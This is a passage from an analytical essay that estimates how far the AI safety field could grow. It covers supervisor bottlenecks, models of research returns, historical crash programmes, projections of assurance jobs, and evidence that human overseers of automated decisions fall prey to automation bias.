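Such organisations would add nobody to the field by hiring more senior people from other safety employers. A critic of METR recognised about half its staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably be doing similar work elsewhere if METR hadn't hired them. Someone at METR replied that it tries not to draw people away from other good work and hadn't greatly reduced the talent available to others. If the critic is right, METR adds about one person to the field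 for every two it hires.

New money would help most where supervisors or good candidates are already available. With more funding, the employer that turned away exceptional applicants could presumably have hired some of them. Donations could also buy computing power or pay experienced engineers while they learn a new field. New donors could support projects that Coefficient Giving won't fund, whatever their merits, because of its public position.

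### How fast could supervisors multiply?

Suppose each senior supervises three juniors for three years, half of the juniors become seniors, and 10 per cent of seniors leave each year. Each senior then produces 3 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.5 new seniors a year. After departures, the number of seniors grows at a yearly rate of

g = (j × p) / d − q = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

where j is the number of juniors per senior, p the share who become seniors, d the years of training and q the share of seniors who leave each year. If the field starts with 200 seniors and 600 juniors, it has 800 workers, or four per senior. The time T needed to reach W workers is

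T = ln(W / 800) / g

The field would need about 19 years to reach 1.7 million workers, or one per cent of the American labour force. This assumes continuous growth, in which juniors qualify throughout the year and immediately take on juniors of their own. If the 40 per cent growth came in a single step each year, it would take 23 years. If every junior had to finish three full years before supervising anyone, it would take about 29 years.

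All the inputs are illustrative. The table changes one input at a time, making it twice as favourable and then half as favourable, and uses the continuous version throughout.

| Input | Starting value | Years if twice as favourable | Years if half as favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors per senior | 3 | 8 | 54 |
| Share of juniors who become seniors | 50% | 9 | 51 |
| Length of training | 3 years | 9 | 51 |
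| Seniors who leave each year | 10% | 17 | 26 |
| Seniors at the start | 200 | 17 | 21 |

The number of juniors per senior matters most, by a small margin, because it affects both how fast the number of seniors grows and how many people work under each of them. But a senior with six juniors may teach each of them less. If only a quarter of those juniors became seniors, growth would be no faster than before, and the field would reach 1.7 million in 18 years instead of 19. Starting with twice as many seniors would save less than two years.

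The field has grown much more slowly than in the model. The model's continuous growth rate of 0.4 compounds to 49 per cent a year, while technical safety work has grown by 21 to 26 per cent a year, going by McAleese's figures. At those slower rates, 800 people would become 1.7 million in 33 to 40 years. Either seniors produce fewer new seniors than the model assumes, or employers aren't using all the supervision they have.

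### How much of the limit do employers choose?

In the model, the field has to train every senior itself, but other fields have taken in people trained elsewhere. Francis Crick and Max Delbrück trained as physicists before they helped to found molecular biology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, recruited established physicists, chemists and engineers. It employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, but most of them built and ran plants, so it's a better precedent for a large workforce supporting a core of researchers than for mass employment in research.

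Recruiting senior people from outside the field makes the most difference early on. In the model, the number of seniors grows from 200 to about 660 in three years, and the total workforce reaches 2,700. If the field also recruited 200 experienced outsiders a year who could supervise from the start, it would have about 1,800 seniors and a total workforce of 7,300 by then.

The frontier labs employ many possible recruits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of their employees signed an open letter warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it, 金融界 reports. If a tenth of them moved to outside safety groups, those groups would gain about 130 people who already know how the newest models work. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up equity, and some signatories probably work on safety already. People new to safety work may also need time before they can supervise, because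 even an excellent engineer who knows how to run a team may not know which safety questions are worth pursuing.

Employers could also lower their hiring bar, but this helps only if they have unused capacity. If every senior already has three juniors, a weaker recruit takes a place that a stronger one could have had. Taking someone with a 40 per cent chance of success can make sense when places are empty, especially if a four-week trial limits what is lost if they fail. Some places are empty, and not only in fellowships. MATS Research found large organisations that clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal limits on headcount, which a manager could raise without training anybody.

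Caution in hiring is easier to defend for some jobs than for others. A junior researcher's failed experiment mainly wastes time and computing, but a company may release a dangerous model if an evaluator wrongly concludes that it is safe. Evaluators also handle secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with early access to unreleased models has good reason to be careful about whom it hires.

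The rules auditors work under may affect recruitment as much as employers' caution does. Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks clear regulation could persuade more lab employees to join, even without equity, and that the field could then expand very quickly. A proposal in Massachusetts would give independent auditors advance access to models and the power to question AI companies. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reports a worry that too few people have the right skills to staff such a strong system, and that training them may take longer than many realise.

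Painter could be right about the long run and Irwin about the first years. A law can create demand for auditors on a fixed date, while people may wait to change jobs until they know the work and the funding will last. If the law took effect a year after it passed, a three-year training programme would be too slow to supply the first auditors, and many of them would have to come from the labs. They would know the systems well, but some would be checking the work of former colleagues, possibly while still holding shares in the company.

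## Would many more researchers produce much more safety?

Even with enough supervisors, a hundred times as many researchers wouldn't produce a hundred times as much safety if many of them made the same discoveries or had to wait for one another's results. Economists have studied both problems in science and industry, and their formulas give a rough idea of how fast the returns from adding researchers might fall.

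### From researchers to ideas

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For a given state of knowledge, the flow of new ideas is proportional to

L^λ

where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams unknowingly do the same experiment. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With a λ of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers have only ten times as many ideas, so each has a tenth as many as before.

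| λ | Ideas with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 1,550 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 247 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,550 times |

The last column shows how much McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents would have to grow to reach one per cent of the American labour force, if all the new people did research.

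Published values of λ span most of the range in this table. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with signs of publication bias and higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use 1 as their benchmark and 0.75 as a check, and say there is no consensus. They cite one economist who considered values above 1, because researchers may help one another through networks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the 0.75 from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, while the model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows any value above 0 and up to 1.

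Some of the disagreement is about how to measure research effort. Bloom and his co-authors divide spending by wages, so a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one person. This already adjusts for falling talent, which λ would have to include if effort were measured by a simple headcount. They also expect duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows slowly. If so, λ would be lower for a rapid expansion of AI safety than for a gradual one.

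Nobody can directly measure the right value for AI safety. Erdil and colleagues report that models that include research effort often don't explain progress significantly better than a model that ignores it. They also warn that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. AI safety has this problem, as the dispute over McAleese's count shows, and it also lacks an agreed measure of output. Counting papers would give a method that makes models reliably honest the same weight as a minor variation on an old test.

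### Do ideas get harder to find?

Even if researchers never duplicated one another's work, the next discovery might be harder than the last. The full formula for growth in knowledge, A, is

(1/A) × (dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × L^λ

where θ is a constant and β measures how much harder progress gets as knowledge accumulates. Bloom and colleagues looked for this effect by dividing growth by the number of researchers behind it. The best-known result concerns computer chips, whose number of transistors has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Counting the companies' research spending more narrowly lowers the figure to 8, and a broader count raises it to 26.

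Research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year in work to raise crop yields, and at a similar rate in work to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Most of that fall comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the rest from growth slowing by less than a factor of two.

When the number of researchers grows steadily, knowledge grows at λ/β times that rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β. If the same values held for safety research, increasing staff by 21 per cent a year would eventually increase knowledge by about 6 per cent a year.

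But those values describe whole economies, and safety research is young enough that many easy discoveries may remain. Bloom and his co-authors also define an idea as a proportional improvement, so they find that exponential growth gets harder to sustain. Safety research may only need to solve a limited set of problems before AI systems become too powerful, rather than sustain exponential growth. The benefit of adding researchers would then depend on how many of those problems people can work on at the same time.

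### Which safety problems can people divide up?

Testing is easy to divide. A hundred people can each try a model on different tasks without relying on one another's work. Much the same is true of building datasets, replication (repeating published experiments to see whether the results hold) and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails).

People doing this kind of work can still duplicate each other's findings. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws and each red-teamer, working alone, has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given one. Ten red-teamers would find about 96 flaws, a hundred would find about 634, and a thousand would find nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase multiplies the findings by 6.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. The second multiplies them by only 1.6, for a λ of about 0.2. A manager can reduce the overlap by assigning each person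 a different part of the model, but only if someone knows how to divide the model.

Other work has to happen in order. A team that trains a model to be honest can't design the next experiment until it knows how the last one failed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, for tasks that are only partly divisible. If a share p of the work can be divided among N workers, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

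S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If nine-tenths of the work can be divided, 100 people are about 9 times as fast as one, and no number of people can be more than 10 times as fast. The formula with λ has no such ceiling, so it may overstate the gains for a very large field. The same paper mentions Brooks's law, under which communication overhead rises with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950.

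*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an even more pessimistic case, in which researchers spend so much time waiting for experiments that the growth in knowledge is proportional to the logarithm of their number. Going from 600 researchers to 60,000 would then speed up progress by only 72 per cent.

How much of the work has to happen in order also depends on the tools. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they normally have to try one round of changes before planning the next, but an accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Epoch AI calls such tools parallelization technology. In safety research, a shared set of deliberately flawed models could similarly let many teams test their detection methods at once, without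 each team having to train its own models.

### Two views of alignment

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the hardest part of alignment can't be divided. He illustrates this with an invented project of 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, however many people help. Forty people could finish the project in 25 years, with four on the long tasks and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people would finish no sooner.

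Soares thinks a large number of researchers could study how a particular AI system thinks, if they had good tools for looking inside it. But he writes that "alignment work that requires having a good conceptual or theoretical framework is more serial". In the worst case, one generation has to grow up with a flawed theory before some of its members know enough, and are still young enough, to replace it.

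In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for billion-dollar alignment projects on the scale of the Moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. He considers alignment a machine-learning problem that people can solve by experiment, much as they made AI more capable. He argues that because the machine-learning community is so much larger than the alignment field, recruiting from it can "dramatically multiply the level and quality of effort going into solving alignment". He thinks the slow progress so far is almost no evidence that the problem is too hard, because so few people have tried to solve it.

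In Aschenbrenner's example of the research he wants, people would devise a way to detect whether a model is honest without relying on human supervision, since humans won't be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves. They would then test it on today's models. Many teams could do this at once with different methods. But he also complains that barely any of the roughly 300 alignment researchers at the time were working on the core difficulty. If he was right, the field needed to choose better problems as well as add people, and newcomers might work on the same problems as existing researchers.

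A commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that once it's clear how to do it in principle, an enormous number of engineers could help with the rest. Another commenter thought the field might manage without a complete theory if practical methods worked well enough on each generation of AI for that generation to help align the next.

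Soares and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about whether trial and error on current models can produce methods that work on much more capable ones. If it can, thousands of researchers could contribute now. If it can't, most of them would be doing the part of the work that can be divided among many people, which in Soares's example doesn't determine when the work finishes. A reader of Aschenbrenner's essay raised the worse possibility that aligning AI with human values in general is impossible because humans disagree so much. In that case no number of researchers could achieve it, though they might still get an AI system to do what one reasonable person wants.

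Soares's argument doesn't imply that the field should stay small. A larger field can pursue many long lines of research at once, which helps when nobody knows which ones will succeed. It is also more likely to include someone who has a rare insight. If each researcher has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a crucial idea, the chance that somebody finds it is 26 per cent in a field of 600 and 95 per cent in a field of 6,000. These odds assume that the newcomers are as able as existing researchers and that they don't all work on the same fashionable topic.

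### Apollo, the atomic bomb and the genome

People who want a very large safety effort often cite past crash programmes. The figures below are rounded and count different things.

| Programme | Size | Who did the work | Goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | About 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s | NASA's own staff made up less than a tenth; contractors employed most of the others, largely to build and test equipment | Land people on the Moon before 1970 | A landing in 1969; a workforce less than half its peak size by 1970 |
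| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 | A few thousand worked at the Los Alamos laboratory; most of the others built and ran plants | Make a working atomic bomb | Two bombs dropped in August 1945; many scientists back at universities |
| Human Genome Project | About 2,800 researchers over 13 years | Mostly scientists and technicians at 20 main centres | Read about 3 billion letters of DNA to a set accuracy | Completion in 2003, ahead of schedule; a steep fall in the cost of sequencing |
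| Doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget | From nearly $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 | Mostly university researchers, including many students and postdocs | Better health, with no single finish line | Nearly flat budgets; a fall in the success rate of grant applications from about 30 to about 20 per cent |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo mostly employed people to build things rather than to do research. The genome project was closer to a large research effort, but its work was unusually easy to divide because each centre could take a stretch of DNA and everyone knew what a finished piece looked like.

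The first three programmes also had clear tests of success, such as whether a bomb exploded. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system more capable than its examiners is safe, so managers of a safety programme would find it harder to tell which teams to expand and which to close.

The Manhattan Project supports the case for pursuing several approaches at once. It tried three ways of enriching uranium and also built reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 its scientists realised that their original design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work, so Los Alamos shifted much of its staff to another design and tested it successfully a year later. Los Alamos could do this so quickly because some people there had already been working on the alternative.

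The growth of the National Institutes of Health is the closest match for a general expansion of safety research, because the money went to many independent groups with open-ended goals. Universities hired staff and put up buildings as though the growth would continue. When it stopped, many more scientists were competing for grants, including young ones who had entered the field during the boom. Donors to AI safety could create the same problem by doubling the field in five years and then holding its budget flat, though this doesn't show that the extra NIH research was useless.

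In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese offered his own comparisons, which he said ChatGPT had produced with a web search. His figure of 400,000 people for Apollo matches the usual one. His figure of 3,000 researchers for the genome project is about right as a total over the project's whole life, but it can't be compared with full-time equivalents in a single year. He also says CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has about 3,000 researchers on site. CERN does employ roughly that many people, but most are engineers, technicians and administrators.

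He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The genome project supports this, but one of his other examples, the ITER fusion reactor, is still under construction after almost twenty years. His list is also selective, since people remember the programmes that worked. One reader accepted that a few thousand might be enough for AI safety, but thought recruiting too few would be much worse than recruiting too many.

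### How much does Jones's model say to spend?

Jones approaches the question from the value of the result. His 2025 model of extinction risk from AI contains no researchers. Spending reduces the risk directly, and he chooses by assumption how well it does so. With total spending x measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^x

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ the share of it that money can remove, and ξ the part of that share that one full year of GDP would remove. His standard values are 1 per cent for δ₀ and one half for both φ and ξ. The first year's worth of GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and the second lowers it to 0.625 per cent.

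Spending the recommended 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years would leave a risk of 0.67 per cent. If spending a full year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, the recommendation falls to 7.2 per cent. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, the recommended spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. One per cent would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

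A simple check suggests that the recommended shares are too high. Jones values a life at $10 million, so removing all the removable risk, half a percentage point, would be worth $50,000 per person. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in single years of consumption but treats ten years of income as one unit. With the same unit for both, the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety under the standard assumptions, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

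Spending would become worthwhile if the risk were above roughly 2.5 per cent, or if the first dollars were about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. Both are possible. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Under his assumption about effectiveness, removing a quarter of a percentage point of risk would cost more than $30 trillion, which is pessimistic for a small field.

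Extra spending would also have to attract more researchers, and they would have to produce more ideas. Suppose spending rose from $1 billion to $310 billion a year, all of it on researchers' pay. With the high supply elasticity of 4 used earlier, the number of researchers would rise about 98-fold, and with a λ of 0.5 they would produce 10 times as many ideas. With the low elasticity of 0.25, there would be about 3 times as many researchers and 1.8 times as many ideas.

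### Can low returns still justify more researchers?

Hiring more researchers can be worth the money when the stakes are high enough, even if a hundredfold expansion yields only ten times as many ideas. The marginal return is lower still, because in the formula one more researcher adds λ times the average output per researcher. With a λ of 0.5, a newcomer adds half that average.

Suppose 1,000 more researchers cost $1 billion a year, including computing. If a life is valued at $10 million, they would have to save 100 lives a year in expectation to break even. Among 340 million Americans, that means lowering the probability of extinction by 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that the 1,000 existing researchers lower that probability by 1 in 10,000 each year, and that safety rises in proportion to ideas. Even with a λ of 0.2, doubling their number would lower it by another 15 in a million, about 50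 times the break-even amount. The expansion would still break even if the original 1,000 lowered the risk by only 2 in a million.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention, even without appealing to the distant future.

The case for adding researchers is strongest while the field is small. If λ is 0.5, adding 1,000 researchers to a field of 1,000 produces about eight times as many extra ideas as adding them to a field of 100,000.

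The case for hiring more researchers fails if their work has no effect on the risk, and nobody can measure whether that effect is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. Some research may even increase the risk. Soares believes that most alignment research that also makes AI more capable does more harm than good, because it uses up time that the slow, sequential work needs. A funder would also have to compare hiring more researchers with other ways of lowering the same risk, such as better security at the labs.

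A good case for hiring 1,000 more researchers is also not enough to justify hiring 1.7 million. At $1 million each, 1.7 million researchers would cost $1.7 trillion a year and would have to lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points annually to break even. If the first 1,000 lower it by 0.01 points, a field of 1.7 million would lower it by 0.41 points with a λ of 0.5, but by only 0.044 points with a λ of 0.2, which is too little to cover the cost.

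## How many jobs could safety work outside research provide?

Under the assumptions below, assurance work could provide between about 18,000 and 700,000 jobs in the United States by 2035, with a middle estimate of about 107,000. Even the highest figure is less than 0.5 per cent of the labour force. Many of these jobs already exist under other names.

### What assurance workers do

An AI auditor compares what a company does with what a law, a standard or the company's own policy says it should do. She might read test records and ask engineers why they released a model before a test had finished. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance staff probably need some mix of skills in machine learning, law and technical standards, but nobody has settled which mix. British assurance companies say they have trouble finding people with all of these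 skills.

Security staff protect the models. On a given day, one might check who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), investigate a suspicious login and close a gap in the network. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* says analysts typically need a degree in computing and experience in an IT department, though some enter the field with a high-school diploma, training and certificates.

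Misuse testers try to make a model help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. They record which attempts work and repeat them after the developer has made changes. Inventing new attacks takes programming skill, and judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist. Other people monitor AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. When an agent opens a file unrelated to its task, the person on duty reads the log and decides whether to stop the agent. This resembles the work of a security control room, and someone with IT experience could probably learn it in a few months.

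Labellers judge a model's outputs, for instance by marking which of two answers is more honest. They can often start after a few hours or days of instruction, unless the answers concern medicine or law. Content moderators look at posts, images or chats that users or software have flagged and decide, often within a minute, whether to remove them. They usually spend some weeks learning the rules.

When an AI system causes harm, someone has to collect the records, establish what happened and notify the authorities. Compliance officers already do similar work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*, they typically need a bachelor's degree but no previous experience, and learn the rest on the job.

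A human overseer checks automated decisions about people. At a bank, she might read the loan applications that a program recommends rejecting and overturn some of the recommendations. She needs to know more about lending than about AI, but she also needs to know what mistakes the program tends to make.

### How large are the comparable occupations?

American statistics have no category for AI assurance, so the best available comparison is with similar occupations. The shares in the last column are rough judgements.

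| Group | Size | Share that could count as AI safety today |
|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts, United States, 2025 | 192,900 | At most 10% |
| Compliance officers, United States, 2025 | 436,400, of whom about 52,000 in finance and insurance | 1–2% |
| Staff of the American nuclear regulator, mid-2020s | About 2,800 | Almost none |
| Safety staff of the American aviation regulator, mid-2020s | About 7,500 | Almost none |
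| People who review content for Meta, many through contractors | About 15,000 | Perhaps 10% |
| AI assurance workers, United Kingdom, 2024 | About 12,600 | More than half |

The 10 per cent for security comes from CyberSeek (2025), an American project that tracks cybersecurity jobs. It found that about that share of employers recruiting for such jobs asked for AI skills. This is a generous upper limit, because many of these employers want people who can use AI to protect ordinary networks, which doesn't make AI systems safer.

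CyberSeek puts the worldwide cybersecurity workforce at about 5 million, including IT staff with significant security duties. ISC2, a professional association, counted 5.5 million and said the world needed another 4.8 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. This gap was the difference between the number of people working in security and the number that survey participants said their organisations required, not the number of funded vacancies. In *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), ISC2 dropped the estimate because participants now considered a lack of critical skills more important than a lack of people. Any published estimate of a "gap" in AI assurance will face the same problem.

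Nuclear and aviation safety are more useful as precedents than as sources of AI safety workers. The American nuclear regulator has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 working reactors. An AI regulator with 30 employees for each of ten frontier developers would have a staff of 300.

No reliable count of data labellers exists. Appen, a labelling company, has advertised that it has more than a million contractors, but many people who register with such companies work only a few hours a month or not at all.

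Only the British figure describes AI assurance itself. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in Britain and employed 12,572 people. Only 84 of the companies specialised in it. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified businesses such as consultancies, and 33 had built assurance for their own use. The total includes people who run technical tests and people who provide training or advice on procedures, such as helping a retailer write an AI policy. Their work addresses unfair or inaccurate systems as well as dangerous ones.

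### What "green jobs" show about a broad label

The American government's attempt to count green jobs shows how much the total depends on the definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found 3.4 million in 2011, about 2.6 per cent of employment, by counting jobs that produced goods and services that benefit the environment. School bus drivers could count because buses replace car journeys, and shop assistants could count if they sold second-hand goods. The Bureau also asked businesses how many of their workers spent more than half their time making the business's own operations greener, and found about 855,000 such jobs for the same year, a quarter as many.

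A broad definition would do the same for AI safety. If 68 million Americans each spent one hour of a 40-hour week checking what an AI system had written, their checking would add up to 1.7 million full-time equivalents, enough to reach the one-per-cent mark without creating any jobs. Most of that checking would also be for wrong dates and clumsy sentences, which is quality control rather than safety work. The estimate below includes only jobs whose main task is checking or protecting AI systems, plus the full-time equivalent of reviews that people do for that purpose.

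### Which jobs does the law create?

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each year from 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

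The number of auditors that such a law needs is

A = F × d / 220

where F is the number of companies it covers, d the working days that one audit takes, added up over everyone on the team, and 220 the working days in a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are probably covered, and perhaps five others. If an audit takes two people a full year, d is 440 and ten companies need 20 auditors. With ten people on each audit, they need 100. A law covering 5,000 companies, with 44 days for each audit, would need 1,000.

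The fines may be too small to guarantee even these jobs. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit took ten auditors at $400,000 each a year, it would cost $4 million, more than any single fine. A developer that skipped the audit would still risk several fines at once and bad publicity.

California took a different approach with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to commission an audit, so on its own it creates no demand for them. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must be registered with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the text, auditors must list their certifications, describe the standards they apply and report any gaps in the access a client gave them. Accountants who follow their own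 profession's rules automatically satisfy several of these requirements, which should help accountancy firms win some of the work. California enacted a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. A state Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates for their proven expertise.

AB 1405 also limits how auditing companies can use people they hire from the labs. An auditing company may not assign someone to a client that employed them during the previous 12 months in work the audit covers. The limit on auditors taking jobs with clients is weak, because it applies only while they are working on the client's audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

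The European Union's AI Act could affect far more people. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule it and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments may waive this for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

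Article 14 does not set a number of overseers, and a company can usually give the task to someone it already employs. A recruiter who used to read 200 applications may now read 40 that a program has ranked, and approve or change the ranking. This counts as human oversight under the Act, but her employer may have fewer recruiters than before. The two-person check is one of the few parts of the law that directly requires more labour for each decision.

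Demand that depends on law can also disappear. In July 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that governments' turn towards deregulation would probably remove compliance as a reason to buy assurance. Illinois and California have since moved towards regulation, Illinois despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, which objects to any state law that regulates AI developers. A federal law that overrode state laws could end the audit requirement before the first audit takes place. DSIT found that, without a legal duty, most customers buy assurance mainly to protect their reputation.

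### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The estimate is for the United States in 2035. It starts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of 233,400 information security analysts and 453,100 compliance officers in that year, and from roughly 20,000 American companies with at least 500 employees. The number of human overseers, in full-time equivalents, is

O = D × s × m / (60 × 1,700)

where D is the number of high-risk automated decisions in a year, s the share that a person reviews, m the minutes per review and 1,700 the hours in a working year. The low case has 1 billion decisions, of which people review 5 per cent for three minutes each. The middle case has 2 billion, 20 per cent and five minutes, and the high case 5 billion, 50 per cent and ten minutes.

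| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audits | 10 companies, 2 auditors each: 20 | 5,000 companies, 0.2 each: 1,000 | 50,000 companies, 0.3 each: 15,000 |
| Securing AI systems | 2% of security analysts: 4,700 | 10%: 23,300 | 30%: 70,000 |
| Compliance and incident reports | 1% of compliance officers: 4,500 | 5%: 22,700 | 15%: 68,000 |
| Misuse testing and agent monitoring | A tenth of large companies employ 1 person: 2,000 | Half employ 2: 20,000 | All employ 10: 200,000 |
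| Human oversight of decisions | 1,500 | 19,600 | 245,000 |
| Labelling and moderation, out of an assumed 100,000 full-time equivalents | 5%: 5,000 | 20%: 20,000 | All: 100,000 |
| Total | about 18,000 | about 107,000 | about 700,000 |
| Share of today's labour force | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.4% |

All the inputs except the official projections and the number of large companies are guesses, and the high total is nearly 40 times the low one, so the middle column is a plausible case rather than a forecast. The table does show where large numbers of jobs could come from. In the high case, overseeing decisions and watching agents provide almost two-thirds of the jobs, while external audits, which get most of the legal attention, provide about 2 per cent.

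The British figures can be used to roughly check these estimates. Britain has 12,572 assurance workers in a labour force of about 36 million, or 0.035 per cent. The same share of the American labour force would be about 60,000 people, which is between the low and middle estimates. American demand may be lower than this today, since DSIT found that Britain's market is larger than America's relative to the size of the economy.

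British projections for 2035 are more optimistic. DSIT thought the market could grow from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion at its recent pace, and the UK government later gave a figure of £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to the use of AI come down. If output per worker didn't change, these sums would mean about 81,000 and 234,000 British jobs, equivalent to roughly 390,000 and 1.1 million in a labour force the size of America's. The higher projection, read generously, therefore implies that about two-thirds of one per cent of the labour force would work in assurance. The number of jobs would halve if AI tools let each assurance worker check twice as many systems.

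The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much slower growth. It projects 40,600 more security analysts and 16,700 more compliance officers between 2025 and 2035, a total of 57,300 for all kinds of work. In the middle estimate, 46,000 people from these two occupations work on AI. Unless the projections are far too low, most of those 46,000 would be existing analysts and officers who move from other systems to AI. Official projections tend to extrapolate from the past and may not account for the effect of new laws.

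Reaching 1.7 million would take a million more jobs than even the high case provides. Supervising AI agents could, in principle, supply them. If American businesses ran 100 million agents at once, a rule requiring one person for every hundred agents would create a million jobs. Supervision costs would rise with the number of agents a company ran, so employers would press hard for a looser ratio.

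### Do human overseers catch machine errors?

Oversight jobs reduce risk only if the overseers notice when the AI is wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea", and experiments mostly support his scepticism.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in 2023. Each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

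| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. This tendency to trust a machine too much is called automation bias. The test included only five of these radiologists and took place outside normal clinical work, so the exact percentages may not apply in hospitals.

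Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were generally unable to do what the policies expected. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

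An overseer can also do harm by overruling correct decisions. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the overseer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share f of its correct decisions, the final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

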